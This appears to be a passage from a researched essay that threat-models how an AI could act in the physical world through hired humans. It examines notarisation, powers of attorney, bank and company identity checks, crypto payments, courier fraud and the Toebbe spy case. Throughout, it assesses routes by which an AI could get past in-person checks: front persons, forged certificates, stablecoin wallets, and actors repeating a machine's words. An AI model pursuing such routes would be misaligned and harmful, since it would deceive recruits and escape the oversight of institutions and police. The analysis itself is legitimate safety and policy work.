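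### Germany and England

German law allows video for fewer transactions and demands stronger proof of identity. German notaries are lawyers who, for the most formal documents, must establish what the parties want, explain the legal consequences and read the text aloud to them. Since August 2022, people have been able to found a limited company by video, through a system run by the Federal Chamber of Notaries. Signers use the chip and PIN of an electronic identity card, and the notary compares the face on the call with a photo from an official chip. An impostor with a convincing fake face would therefore also need a card that a state had issued to a real person, along with its PIN. For contracts for the sale of land, the parties or their representatives must still appear in person.

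In England, a person normally has to sign a power of attorney in front of a witness but needs very little proof of identity. Notaries there mainly prepare documents for use abroad, and most people never need one. The witness is needed because the Powers of Attorney Act 1971 requires a document that authorises someone to act for another person to be a deed. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, concluded in 2019 that the witness must be physically present even when the signer signs on a screen. But the witness can be almost any adult who isn't a party to the deed, and doesn't have to check who the signer is. Banks and the Land Registry compensate for this with their own checks.

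An AI with a hired person could therefore meet England's requirement of physical presence more easily than Germany's requirements for a video call.

### Someone has to sign the first document

A *power of attorney* is a document in which a principal authorises another person, called an agent in the legal sense, to act for them. NASS lists powers of attorney among the documents that typically require a notary. Suppose a land office wants the supposed investor from the first section to sign a deed. He could send somebody with a notarised power of attorney, but he would have to appear before a notary to sign it. If he sends somebody else to the notary, that person also needs a power of attorney, and the same problem recurs.

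In the chain P₀ → P₁ → … → Pₙ, each person authorises the next, and Pₙ goes to the land office. If every authorisation must be notarised, *n* people must appear before notaries and one more must appear at the land office, *n* + 1 in all. P₀ signs on nobody else's authority, however long the chain is.

An AI cannot be P₀, even where the notary accepts video. A principal must be a legal person, meaning a human being or an entity such as a company. An AI is neither, so a power of attorney that openly named one as principal would authorise nobody. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of US law, comments that a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent, and treats programs as instruments of the people who use them. Idaho and Utah have since passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person.

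A company can be a principal, but a human has to sign for it. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that a person could form a limited liability company, bind it to follow a program's decisions and then withdraw, leaving the program in practical control. Other scholars dispute that the law allows this, and a human would still have to sign to set up the arrangement.

So P₀ must be a human, or at least appear to be one. This could happen in several ways, which differ in how much they burden the sponsor.

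The simplest way around an in-person check is for a willing person to sign as themselves. Suppose the AI persuades a woman called Petra to be the owner on paper. She takes her own passport to a notary and willingly signs a power of attorney. The notary's certificate is true, and the chain of authority ends with a real person. But Petra is now the principal in law as well as on paper. She can revoke the power of attorney or keep whatever she owns in her name, and the AI has no standing to sue her, so the arrangement lasts only as long as she cooperates.

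Someone could also sign under a false name. To sign as an invented person, they would need false documents, and a search of data sources should find little or no history for the name. Impostors use the names of real landowners because those names have a history, but a real owner may find out and object. Alabama's act allows county probate judges to offer owners a free alert when someone records a document in their name. Such an alert cannot help if the principal is invented, because there is no owner to receive it.

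Finally, the certificate itself could be a forgery, in which case nobody appeared before a notary. To guard against this, HB426 recommended that title agents speak to the notary and confirm that the notary is on the state's list, and a Missouri bill would make it a serious felony for anyone who isn't a notary to obtain a notary's stamp.

A Virginia bill, HB 929, would shift more of the loss from a false notary certificate onto the person whose name is on the document. Many states have adopted the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, under which a bank that accepts an "acknowledged" power of attorney in good faith can generally rely on the signature. Virginia defines "acknowledged" as verified before a notary, and the bill would change this to "purportedly verified", so a bank could be protected even if the certificate later proved false. Honest agents would find it easier to use genuine documents,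 since banks would have less reason to refuse them, but someone could also do more with a document that only looks notarised before anyone checks it. The tracker's last entry for the bill, from February 2026, shows it advancing in the House.

The regress therefore doesn't stop an AI that can find a Petra. Without one, the sponsor must use a false name or a forgery. Both are crimes for any human who takes part, and a careful verifier has some chance of catching them. The AI's lack of legal personality is a firmer limit, because deception can't change it. The AI can't own anything or enforce a promise in its own right, though it can direct someone who can.

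### Who would ask for a notarised document?

Recruits would seldom ask for a notarised document. Most demands for notarisation come from institutions that handle land, wills, court papers or powers of attorney, and from company registers in countries such as Germany. Most US states let people form a limited liability company without a notary.

The freelancer in the first section collected parcels, rented a storage unit and registered a company. He can do all of this in his own name, so none of it would normally require a notarised document from the sponsor. US and English law even allow an agent to make a contract for an *undisclosed principal* without mentioning that anyone else is involved, though the agent is then personally bound by it.

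A sponsor faces the regress only when it needs something that its recruit can't or won't hold, such as a house whose owner must stay the same while recruits come and go. Otherwise the recruit can hold it in his own name. A storage unit's landlord, for example, sees a tenant with a driving licence who pays the rent, and has no reason to ask who sent him.

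## Opening a bank account in a branch

The freelancer who registered a company for the supposed investor will soon need a bank account for it, and banks must ask for more information than landlords do. Most countries base their money-laundering laws on the recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body. These laws require a bank to verify the customer's identity, find out who owns or controls the customer if it is a company, and understand what the account is for. The bank must then keep checking that the account's transactions fit what it learned. Banks can make these checks in a branch or remotely.

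### The owner has to be a human being

The FATF defines a customer's *beneficial owner* as the natural person who ultimately owns or controls the customer, or on whose behalf someone carries out a transaction. A natural person is a human being, so nobody could truthfully name an AI as the beneficial owner on the bank's form.

In the United States, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN's Proposed CDD Rule* (2026), a bank must identify everyone who holds 25% or more of a company's equity, and one individual with significant responsibility for running it. If the freelancer owns all the shares and manages the company, he fills both roles, and his form is arguably accurate even though he takes instructions from someone he has never met. If he tells the bank that he believes the investor owns the company, the bank must identify the investor and verify that identity, so an AI sponsor would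 need a false one. A recruit who answers the bank's questions fully therefore causes an AI sponsor more trouble than one who puts everything in his own name.

A bank may rely on what the customer says about the company's ownership unless it learns of facts that reasonably call the answer into question. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which writes these rules, distinguishes between verifying a person's identity and establishing that the person really owns or controls the company. Banks often have no official record to compare the answer with, because the US administration has eliminated most reporting of beneficial ownership (Sanneh, 2026, *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements*).

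Since February 2026, US banks have also been free to skip the ownership check when an existing company customer opens another account, unless new facts or their own risk procedures call for it. FinCEN proposed in November to make this permanent. According to Crowell & Moring's *FinCEN Proposes Changes to the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Rule* (2026), the proposal is not in force and comments are open until 19 January 2027.

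### Distance as a risk factor

The FATF's standards used to list business conducted without meeting the customer as an example of a potentially higher-risk situation. In February 2025 the FATF narrowed this example to cases where a bank has not taken appropriate steps to reduce the risk. It explained that dealing with customers at a distance has become standard practice in many countries and that digital identity systems may reduce the risks. The wider aim of the revision was to bring more people into the banking system, since about 1.4 billion have no account.

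EU law had contained a similar qualifier since 2015, so the change mattered most to countries that had followed the old wording closely. The FATF went further in guidance it issued a few months later. *Revised FATF Guidance on Inclusion Finalized*, a commentary from CGAP, a research group that promotes access to finance, reports that when two measures would both deal effectively with a risk, the guidance usually favors the less burdensome one. On that principle, a bank that can get the same assurance from an app has little reason to insist on a visit.

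The guidance includes examples in which someone other than the bank's clerk identifies the customer, or in which the bank limits what a risky customer can do. FATF's announcement describes how Sweden's migration agency confirms an asylum seeker's identity to a bank online. In Singapore, people who pose higher risks, such as those convicted of serious financial crimes, can have a limited-use account that the bank monitors more closely.

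None of these reasons concerns an AI that invents a customer. The qualifier in the new wording covers only banks whose safeguards work, so remote checks are not automatically considered safe. If fake video can get past a bank's selfie check, the bank has not reduced the risk, and the old presumption applies to it again.

### What the law requires in 2026

The US federal regulation *Customer identification program requirements for banks* (eCFR) requires a bank to obtain a customer's name, date of birth, address and an identification number, usually a tax number, before opening an account. The bank must then verify the customer's identity within a reasonable time, which may be after the account has opened. It can use documents, such as a current driving licence or passport, or other methods, such as comparing the customer's details with a credit agency's records. The checks must allow the bank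 to form a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is.

The rule requires a bank's procedures for verifying identity without documents to cover customers who open an account "without appearing in person at the bank". Absence is one of several circumstances that call for extra care, along with unfamiliar documents, but it is not a reason to refuse an account.

A June 2025 order relaxed this rule further by letting banks obtain a customer's tax number from a third party. PYMNTS's *FinCEN Lets Banks Collect Customer Tax Info From Third Parties* quotes FinCEN's director explaining that the way customers deal with banks has changed significantly since Congress passed the underlying law in 2001. The next changes may be stricter. American Banker's *White House issues immigration executive order for banks* (2026) reports that an order of 19 May 2026 gave regulators 180 days to propose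 reforms to the identification rules, though the order is aimed at undocumented workers.

European banks currently have wide discretion over how they identify customers remotely. The guidelines in the European Banking Authority's *Final report and guidelines on the use of remote customer onboarding solutions* (2022) have applied since October 2023, but national regulators add their own positions, and notaries or estate agents may work under different rules. A single EU regulation takes over in July 2027. In Principle's *Remote onboarding of new customers* (2026), by a lawyer at the Polish firm Wardyński & Partners, explains how the draft technical standards under that regulation rank the identification methods.

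- A bank's first choice for a remote customer must be an electronic identity that meets the EU's "substantial" or "high" level of assurance, or a certified trust service such as a qualified electronic signature.
- Video identification and other methods are a fallback, for customers who do not have the first kind or cannot reasonably be expected to provide it.
- A bank that uses the fallback must be able to show its supervisor why. It must also check that the person presenting a document is the person pictured, break off the process if it has doubts, and keep time-stamped copies.

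The draft does not define when a customer "cannot reasonably be expected" to have an electronic identity, so much will depend on supervisors. AMLA, the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority, published its final report, *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards under Article 28(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2026), on 30 September. According to Liang's *European Union sets new identity verification standards under AMLR* (2026), the final version still provides for alternative digital methods. The standards will not be binding until the European Commission adopts them.

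An AI with an invented face would find the European system harder to get past than a selfie check, because the preferred method requires an electronic identity issued to a real person whose identity has been checked. As with personhood credentials, though, the holder may have appeared in person years earlier and can now cooperate with the AI.

Germany's money-laundering act treats inspecting a physical document with the customer present as the benchmark, and other methods must be equally secure. Banks there may read the chip in an identity card. The financial regulator has also allowed video calls with trained staff since 2014, and it tightened the conditions in 2017. A German bank without branches can arrange an in-person check by sending the applicant to a post office, where a clerk examines the document on the bank's behalf. In 2022 the Chaos Computer Club, a German association of hackers,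 showed that it could defeat several commercial video services. The agency responsible for digital health then stopped health insurers from using them, but banks could still use video identification.

When an applicant is not present, Japanese banks can still accept an image of an identity document together with a live photo of the applicant's face. From April 2027 they will generally have to read a chip instead, mainly the one in the national identity card. A forger can alter a picture of a card much more easily than the signed data on its chip. Neither country requires a branch visit, and in both a willing recruit can present his own card.

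### Where banks still ask people to come in

Most remaining requirements to visit a branch come from banks' own policies. Banks often ask for a visit when a company has several owners, because staff have to examine formation documents and work out who may sign. They also commonly ask applicants from abroad to visit, because these applicants may not appear in the credit records and public databases that a US bank uses to check local applicants. The clerk may also never have seen a passport from the applicant's country.

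Banks also send people to a branch when software cannot match their details or suspects a forgery. This practice is the most likely to catch an AI that applies under an invented name, because a made-up person has no credit history or past addresses. It also catches many honest people. The FATF's concern about excluding customers is largely about those who lack formal documents. Banks are least likely to call in a hired local with an ordinary financial history.

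A US bank must report cash transactions above $10,000, and splitting up a deposit to avoid the report is a crime. The bank has to verify the identity of the person who hands over or collects the cash, and record the person or entity they are acting for. Unusually, then, the clerk has to ask whom the customer represents, which is the question an AI sponsor would least want a recruit to answer. The recruit might name the sponsor in good faith, and the bank would then have a report linking a real person to a sponsor nobody can find.

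### The British company register

In the United Kingdom, a company now faces an identity check before it deals with a bank. Companies House, the official register, used to accept directors' names without verifying them. Since 18 November 2025, new directors have had to prove their identity to the register, and existing directors and people with significant control of a company had to do the same over the next year. Acting as a director without verification is an offence.

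Most people can do this online, either with a government app that scans an identity document and their face or, in some cases, by answering security questions on a website. They can also enter their details online and take the document to a Post Office, or go through an authorised agent such as an accountant. The Post Office option is mainly for people who cannot complete the online routes, such as those without the right phone or passport, and nobody has to use it.

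British law also requires every company to have at least one human director. An AI would therefore have to recruit someone, and the new identity check makes it harder to invent a director. Each verified person receives a personal code that Companies House uses to link them to their roles, so someone who lends their name to thirty companies is easier to notice than thirty fictitious directors were.

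If the freelancer lives in Leeds, he can verify his identity on his phone in a few minutes, and the register will correctly show him as a director, whoever gives him instructions.

### What a visit would add

If every bank required a visit, an AI could no longer open an account with a stolen passport image and a synthetic face, or open hundreds of accounts from one server. Each account would belong to someone a clerk had met, so the police would have a person to question. A bank with equipment like that used in NIST's on-site checks could also keep that person's fingerprint.

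The sponsor might still have hired that person. Banks have long experience of this problem, because fraudsters pay people, known as *money mules*, to receive stolen money and pass it on. Some mules know what they are doing, while others believe they have taken a job processing payments. Either way, most hold a real account in their own name.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator, found that 25 firms had removed about 194,000 customers as suspected money mules between January 2022 and September 2023. The firms reported only 37% of them to the National Fraud Database, which other institutions check when someone applies for an account. The other 122,000 or so could apply elsewhere without those reports appearing in the database. Requiring a branch visit would not have helped the next bank identify them, because each could have brought genuine documents.

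Europol, the EU's police agency, coordinates a yearly operation against money mules. In the 2023 round, police in 26 countries identified 10,759 mules and 474 recruiters, and made 1,013 arrests. They found about 23 people whose names were on accounts for every person directing them. This does not prove that police failed to trace the recruiters, since one recruiter normally uses many mules.

Banks discover money mules mainly after the account has opened, by watching how money moves. A student's account may suddenly receive large payments from strangers and empty within hours. Several customers' accounts may be used from the same device, or a victim's bank may report a fraudulent transfer. US rules on anti-money-laundering programmes, published in the eCFR, require banks to monitor accounts and report suspicious transactions. The bank can also compare payments with the purpose stated when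 the account was opened.

How well this would work against an AI sponsor depends on where the sponsor's money comes from. If it comes from fraud, victims will complain, and the bank may freeze the account within days. If the sponsor earned the money and spends it on parcels and storage, there may be no victim and nothing odd about the payments. The official counts cover accounts that firms or police noticed, mostly because of crime, so they can't show how often an account held for somebody else goes unnoticed when its payments look ordinary.

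The sponsor also has to trust the account holder, who could keep the money as easily as Petra could keep a house in her name. A human criminal in the same position can threaten the account holder in person or send someone else to do it.

### Paying recruits without a bank

An AI sponsor may not need a bank account if its recruits accept cryptocurrency. A *self-hosted wallet* is essentially a private key, like the one behind a personhood credential, that lets whoever has it move funds recorded on a public ledger. Software can generate such a key in a moment, without an application form or a clerk. The AI would not legally own the money, but it could spend it. Some marketplaces where agents hire people already pay in cryptocurrency.

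Most such payments would probably use *stablecoins*, tokens whose issuer promises to redeem them at a fixed value, usually one dollar. In June 2026, US regulators proposed requiring issuers to check their customers' identities. According to National Law Review's *FinCEN and Banking Agencies Propose Customer Identification Program Rule for Stablecoin Issuers* (2026), an issuer would have to identify people who deal with it directly, for instance by buying newly issued tokens or redeeming them, but not everyone who later holds one. The agencies considered a duty to check every holder "nearly impossible" to implement. Under the proposal, an AI could therefore receive stablecoins from a client for remote work and pass them to a recruit without any issuer checking its identity. European rules that take effect in 2027 will forbid crypto companies to keep anonymous accounts, but they do not ban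 self-hosted wallets.

The first section gave a way to hold money as an example of something a sponsor must have, but at least one way to hold money involves no human body, identity document or intermediary. This is the clearest counterexample so far to the premise that a sponsor must pass in-person checks.

The sponsor would still lose a lot without a bank account. Many people want their pay sent to one, and a recruit who takes stablecoins usually has to exchange them through a company that checks the recruit's identity. Landlords and registries mostly want a card or a bank transfer. A recruit can pay them and claim the money back, but then the sponsor has to find recruits with savings or trust others with an advance.

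A bank account also helps a sponsor look genuine. When Ines receives her Friday payment by transfer, her statement shows the payer's name, and she may reasonably assume that a bank has checked who is behind it. A payment from a crypto wallet shows only a string of characters. If the foundation proposed switching to stablecoins, she would have another reason to ask for a meeting.

Payments on a public ledger also leave a record that neither party can delete. Anyone who learns which wallet paid Ines can see the other wallets it paid, and may find the remaining recruits through the exchanges where they cashed out. Investigators do this regularly, and they have reason to focus on stablecoins, since PYMNTS reported that the FATF found in June 2025 that most illicit activity on these ledgers now involves them. US law also requires stablecoin issuers to be able to freeze tokens when they receive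 a lawful order. To get frozen tokens back, an AI would need a human to claim them, and that person would have to identify themselves.

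## Meeting the sponsor and handing over cash or goods

A bank clerk has usually never met the customer before, so she can only compare him with a document. A recruit who meets the sponsor can compare him with their earlier messages. Ines has exchanged messages for a month with the man who signs himself Daniel Marsh, so when a visitor comes to her café, she can consider whether he behaves like the person who wrote to her.

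### What a meeting adds to a call

A video call suits an AI sponsor because the AI can look up any message Ines ever sent, agree to a new rate without asking anyone, and show the same synthetic face every week. If she insists on meeting in a café, the person the AI sends has only the records and authority he brought with him.

An hour's conversation is harder to prepare for than a single question about a dropped drill, because Ines can ask about anything from the month and follow up on her visitor's answers. If she brings up an argument about a locked stairwell, the real Marsh will probably remember more about it, but an actor who never read those messages can't. She can also mention a roof that was never on the list. Marsh should look puzzled, but a bluffing actor may say he remembers it.

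She can also ask for something new, for example by saying she will continue only if the foundation pays an assistant to hold the ladder. Marsh can agree, refuse, or tell her who has to approve it, while an actor without instructions has to stall or improvise. The test is limited because many honest officers also have to call the office. An AI can also honour whatever the actor promised, which will make the actor seem to have had the authority to promise it.

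A second meeting tests whether the same person comes back. An AI can easily appear as the same person on every call, but in person it has to get the same man to return, perhaps months later and on a day that Ines chooses. If someone else arrives and claims to be Marsh, she will probably notice, because people are much better at recognising someone they have spent time with than at matching a stranger to a photo. The sponsor could send a "colleague" instead, which would seem normal once or twice. If the same actor keeps coming, he learns more each time, which makes him better at passing her tests but also gives him more to tell an investigator.

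All of this assumes that the visitor relies on his own memory and judgment. He might instead be repeating what a machine tells him.

### A person who speaks a chatbot's words

Corti and Gillespie (2015), in *A truly human interface*, studied what happens when people meet an *echoborg*, their term for a person whose words come from a computer program. The echoborg uses *speech shadowing*, repeating words almost immediately after hearing them. The psychologist Stanley Milgram tried this in the late 1970s with a human supplying the words. In one trial he spoke through 11- and 12-year-old children while teachers interviewed them, and the teachers seemed not to notice.

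One of the three experiments resembles a recruit's meeting. Corti and Gillespie told 41 adults that they would talk for ten minutes with another research participant. Of these, 21 read the replies on a screen, and the other 20 sat facing a graduate student who repeated the replies aloud. In both groups a chatbot chose every reply, and a researcher in another room typed what the participant said into the program. After the conversation, the researchers asked the participants about it before mentioning computers.

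Of the 21 people who read the replies on a screen, 14 said they thought they had been talking to a machine. Only 3 of the 20 who met the student said so, but 15 of those 20 suspected that she was acting or following a script. They also felt less comfortable than those who read the replies on a screen, averaging 3.4 on a ten-point scale against 5.5, and rated their partner no more human-like. Several wondered whether she was very shy or had a disability.

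Another experiment shows how much the participants' expectations mattered. Interrogators typed messages to a chatbot and a person, knowing that one was a machine, and then had to say which was human. All 21 who read the answers as text got it right. Another 20 heard the answers from two students sitting in front of them, one speaking for the chatbot and one for the person, and 18 got it right, a difference that could be due to chance. The chatbot's average score for being human-like rose from 2.1 to 4.1 out of ten when a student spoke its lines, but the real person still scored about twice that.

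In the remaining experiment, 58 people were told they were talking either to someone passing on a chatbot's words or to a person pretending to be a chatbot. The words always came from a chatbot. Of the 28 people who heard them from a student, 22 thought a person was pretending, compared with 11 of the 30 who read them on a screen. People seem to assume that whoever says something also thought of it. Ines could make the same mistake when she judges whether a visitor's words are his own, since a fluent visitor will seem to have thought of what he says.

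She is already suspicious, which makes her more like the interrogators than the people who expected an ordinary chat. But the interrogators could compare the chatbot with a real person, and she would have no one to compare the man with.

The experiments were small. All the students who spoke for the chatbots were women at one London university, and the participants knew they were in a laboratory, which may have made them quicker to suspect acting. The chatbots also conversed poorly by today's standards, and replies took four to six seconds on average in the timed trials. *The Body That Speaks*, a 2016 article by the same researchers, attributes the oddness to the chatbots, not to the use of a human speaker.

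Much less of the oddness would probably remain with a current language model, but nobody appears to have published a repeat using one. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego reported that judges in five-minute text conversations picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a persona. Current voice systems can also answer within about a second. But a visitor to the café would have to match his face and gestures to words he was hearing for the first time, possibly for an hour, and a laboratory chat between strangers does not test whether he could.

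Someone who agrees to repeat a stranger's words while claiming to be Daniel Marsh also knows that he is deceiving the person across the table, whereas the courier in Ines's café could believe he was doing an ordinary job. An AI sponsor would therefore need an accomplice, or someone it could persuade with a very convincing story.

### A signal in Washington

A recruit who is afraid of meetings can ask for physical proof that doesn't require one. *Criminal Complaint* (Van Tromp, 2021), an FBI agent's sworn statement, describes how Jonathan Toebbe, a nuclear engineer for the US Navy, did this. In April 2020 he sent a package of restricted documents to a foreign country, which the court papers don't name, and offered to sell more. The FBI's representative there obtained the package that December, and agents posing as the buyer began writing to Toebbe, who called himself Alice.

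The FBI first proposed that a "trusted friend" in the United States give Toebbe a gift. Toebbe replied that meeting face to face was too risky, and asked for $100,000 in cryptocurrency to show that he was not dealing with "an unwelcome third party". The FBI then suggested a hidden drop site, where each side could leave things for the other without meeting. He objected to this too, because he could not tell whether anyone was watching a place the buyer had chosen. He pointed out that someone who had intercepted his letter would want him to go to such a place.

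He then asked whether the buyer could prove its identity with a signal, perhaps a flag on the roof, that he could see as a tourist in Washington over the Memorial Day weekend. The FBI agreed and told him the signal would be inside the country's main building. CBS News' *Navy nuclear engineer and wife arrested for trying to sell submarine secrets* identifies the building as the embassy. On 31 May 2021, Toebbe wrote that he had seen the signal and revealed for the first time that he lived near Baltimore.

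Four weeks later he left a memory card at a drop site in West Virginia that the FBI had chosen. Agents watched him do it while his wife Diana stood about a metre away, apparently as a lookout. Until then, the buyer had called him only Alice in their correspondence. The FBI arrested the couple in October, and both pleaded guilty in 2022.

The signal was genuine in the sense that it came from the place Toebbe had asked for. The Week's *FBI sting to catch Navy spy* infers from it that the foreign country was cooperating with the United States. If so, his test could not have revealed the trap, as some simple arithmetic shows. Suppose he had started with these estimates, which are only for illustration:

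- a 50% chance that he was writing to the real buyer
- a 30% chance that he was writing to an impostor without access to the embassy
- a 20% chance that he was writing to an impostor who had the country's help

A signal from the embassy rules out an impostor without access to it. The signal should have raised the probability he gave to the buyer being real to 0.5 / 0.7, or about 71%. It should also have raised the probability he gave to an impostor with the country's help, to 0.2 / 0.7, or about 29%.

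The signal Toebbe received showed that his correspondent could arrange something inside a particular building. Physical proof is stronger when fewer others could have arranged it. Almost anyone can pay for a visitor to a café or a flag in a rented window, so an AI sponsor with funds could probably provide either. A signal inside an embassy would be much harder to arrange, because the AI would need help from someone who worked there. The embassy signal is therefore a better test of whether a sponsor is an AI, though it did not reveal that Toebbe's correspondent was the FBI.

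### An impostor who came to the meeting

Toebbe never met anyone who claimed to be his buyer, but an earlier FBI target did. In September 2009, the American space scientist Stewart Nozette, who had held high security clearances, received a phone call from an undercover FBI employee who said he worked for Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. They met the same day at a hotel in Washington, and Nozette said he was willing to sell secrets. In the following weeks, he left answers to questions in a post office box and collected cash there. He pleaded guilty to attempted espionage in 2011.

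Nozette established that a living person had come to meet him. The visitor was an impostor, but he knew what Mossad would want and could discuss terms because an organisation that knew the case had prepared him. He would probably have done well on all of Ines's tests, since he could learn the history, make decisions and return for another meeting. An AI that hires an actor for an afternoon gets much less, and it would have trouble matching this impostor without a loyal human accomplice.

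Many recruits never test their sponsor by meeting in person, including people who have carried out sabotage in Europe for Russian services.

### Transfers between people, through places and over networks

A sponsor and a recruit may have to exchange tools, documents, goods or money even if they never meet to talk. Some transfers need two people present at the same time, such as cash passed across a table or a parcel given to a courier at the door. Others need only a place where one person can leave something for another to collect later, such as an address, a parcel locker or a hidden drop. A bank transfer, a cryptocurrency payment or an emailed file needs neither a meeting nor a physical place.

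Toebbe's case included all of these. He mailed the first documents, declined to meet the friend with a gift, left memory cards at hidden sites, and took his pay in Monero, a cryptocurrency designed to hide who pays whom. Monero could protect him from outsiders who studied the payments, but not from the FBI, which was making them.

Leaving cash or goods at an agreed place lets both sides avoid meeting, but others can watch the place. CyberScoop contrasts Toebbe's payments with those of Robert Hanssen, an FBI supervisor who spied for Russia. Hanssen arranged his pay through hidden drops around Washington, which helped investigators expose him. The FBI arrested him after a drop in Virginia.

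An AI sponsor can get goods to someone without hiring anyone if a business supplies the labour. If it buys a ladder online for Ines, the shop packs it and a driver carries it to her door, as they would for any customer. Neither has a reason to ask who is paying. But the shop and the carrier keep records, so the order can be traced to an account and a payment.

Sending things to the sponsor is harder. If Ines has to return a box of sensors, somebody must pick it up, unless the sponsor has her post it straight to the next recruit. Then no one has to collect it for the sponsor, but each recruit learns the next one's name or address, so an investigator who finds one can find the next.

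Cash is the most awkward thing to move because anyone who holds it can keep it. Fraudsters sometimes have it sent by parcel, and an FBI notice refers to a separate warning about scams in which older people send cash through shipping companies. For large sums, fraudsters often send a person to collect it.

### Fraud in which couriers collect cash and gold

*Courier fraud* is the best-documented scheme in which someone gains a person's trust from a distance and then sends somebody else to their door. According to the City of London Police, it usually starts with an unexpected call from someone claiming to be a police officer or a bank employee. The caller tells the victim that their account is at risk or that they are helping with an investigation. The victim withdraws cash or buys gold or jewellery, and a courier collects it. Those who believe they are helping the police are both victims of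 theft and recruits under a false flag.

The latest American figures are in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. ABC7 Chicago's *Gold Grifters* gives an FBI figure for the year before.

| Period | What the figure covers | Reports | Losses | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US, May to December 2023 | Couriers collecting cash or precious metals | Not given | Over $55 million | FBI |
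| US, 2024 | Gold courier scams | Not given | About $126 million | ABC7 Chicago |
| US, 2025 | Gold courier scams | About 725 | $311.8 million | FBI |
| UK, 2024 | Courier fraud | 1,721 | £19.5 million | City of London Police |
| UK, 2025 | Courier fraud | 1,891 | Over £21 million | City of London Police |

The three American figures may not count the same things, so they are better evidence of growth than of its rate. The average loss per American complaint in 2025 was about $430,000. British police put the average at £15,311 per victim, but dividing their total by the number of reports gives about £11,100, presumably because some people reported failed attempts. The British figures are lower partly because they include thefts of bank cards and PINs, while the American category covers people who turned much of their savings into gold. Both countries count only what victims reported, and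 embarrassment probably keeps many people from reporting.

These victims often checked the courier on arrival. In one check described in the FBI's *Scammers Use Couriers to Collect Cash in Cryptocurrency Investment Scams* (2026), the scammer gives the victim a password or the serial number of a dollar bill, and the courier repeats the password or shows the bill.

A matching bill connects the person at the door with the person on the phone, which is close to the authorship that Ines had such trouble establishing. But it doesn't show whether the caller works for an investment firm or the government, which is what the victim wanted to know. The check may even do harm, since a security procedure that looks honest makes the rest of the story seem more official.

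Meeting more than one courier need not worry a victim either. WTOP's *California man sentenced after Montgomery Co. woman loses over $700K* reports that a man calling himself Freeman persuaded a Maryland woman to buy gold, which FBI agents would supposedly keep safe at the Treasury. On 5 March 2024, she gave five one-kilogram bars to someone she took for a government courier. Three days later, after buying more, she met a different courier in a car park. The change would have been a warning if she had expected to meet Freeman himself, but she expected a courier, who could be a different person each time.

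### How police catch couriers at the collection

After the second collection, the woman called the police, who lured the second courier back. Police in several other cases have also exploited the fact that a courier has to show up at a place and time the victim knows.

WTOP's *Gold bar scammer gets 18 months for targeting elderly in Montgomery Co* (2025) describes a 74-year-old man who had converted more than $1 million into gold. He saw a news report about a similar scheme and contacted the police, who arranged another collection. In July 2024 they arrested Vipul Thakkar when he came for gold worth more than $240,000.

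In Florida, 84-year-old Brian Oliver gave a courier named Sathawane a cardboard box of 68 gold coins worth $200,000, and later realised it was a fraud. According to The Apopka Chief, Oliver then worked with the police on the sting that caught Sathawane. The IRS's *Fraudster sentenced to eighteen years in prison* reports the sentence and an FBI estimate that gold bar scams cost people in Florida more than $33 million in one year.

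A tracker in the parcel can also expose the courier. The Justice Department (2026) describes a Montana case in which a courier named Mohammed picked up what he believed was cash. He found a tracker inside, threw the package out of his vehicle and tried to flee. When officers arrested him, he claimed that he was also a victim of the scheme, but the jury found that he was part of the conspiracy. He had personally collected about $1.7 million in gold and cash.

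Sometimes a third party warns of a scam before any cash or goods are handed over. The Metropolitan Police Department's *Suspects Arrested in an Attempted Gold Bar Scam* (2026) describes an 85-year-old man in Washington who tried to buy more than $200,000 worth of gold bars after scammers posing as federal agents contacted him. The gold dealer told him it was a scam, and police arrested two men who had posed as agents. Like the back office in the alleged $129 million fraud, the dealer could judge the transaction without having heard the caller's story.

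The police succeeded in all these cases, so the cases don't show how often a courier gets away. In most of them, the police got their chance through someone who had lost money or was about to. An AI sponsor that pays its recruits and collects only what it sent them has no such victim. Ines would have little reason to help the police set a trap over a box of sensors that the foundation had paid for, unless she suspected what the sensors were for.

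Catching a courier also doesn't stop the people who sent him. Officials said Sathawane's scheme had organisers in India and several couriers in the United States. Investigators do sometimes reach the organisers. The FBI credits joint operations with Indian police for about 175 arrests in 2025. In one operation that December, Indian police raided an illegal call centre in Noida, arrested six people, and seized cash and devices. Victims' complaints had linked the network to losses of more than $48.7 million. If the caller were an AI, police might still find accounts and computers, but might have nobody to question.

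Couriers don't always know that they are part of a scam. AARP describes a case in Ohio in March 2024 in which someone told an Uber driver to pick up a package from the home of an 81-year-old man who had been receiving threatening scam calls. He thought she had come to rob him, and he shot and killed her. The authorities said that the scammers may have sent her. A driver in her position sees an ordinary delivery job, so a sponsor can get a person to the door without finding an accomplice.

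### What a handover proves

A handover can be judged by the four things that Ines wanted to establish about her visitor.

| | Handed over in person | Left at a place | Sent over a network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Presence | Yes, of whoever brings it | Somebody put it there, possibly a delivery company | No |
| Match | Only if the recruit also checks a document | No | At most the name on a bank account |
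| Authorship | The writer and the courier are connected | The writer arranged the delivery | The writer arranged the payment |
| Backing | Money or goods, but no authority | Money or goods, but no authority | Money, but no authority |

The authorship row holds only if the messages announced the handover in advance. If Marsh writes that a parcel will arrive on Tuesday and it does, Ines can be fairly sure that her correspondent sent it. The handover shows that the sponsor has resources and can get them to her, but she still doesn't know who or what the sponsor is.

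Money still persuades people, and up to a point it should. A recruit's most pressing worry about an unknown client is usually that he won't pay. A payment that clears settles this by ruling out a swindler who planned to take the work for nothing, just as Toebbe's signal ruled out an impostor without access to the embassy. But it doesn't help the recruit distinguish among sponsors that can pay, such as a foundation, an intelligence service or an AI with a crypto wallet, because it makes each of them more likely in the same proportion.

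Regular pay also makes a doubt more expensive to raise, since after a month of Fridays Ines may be relying on the income.

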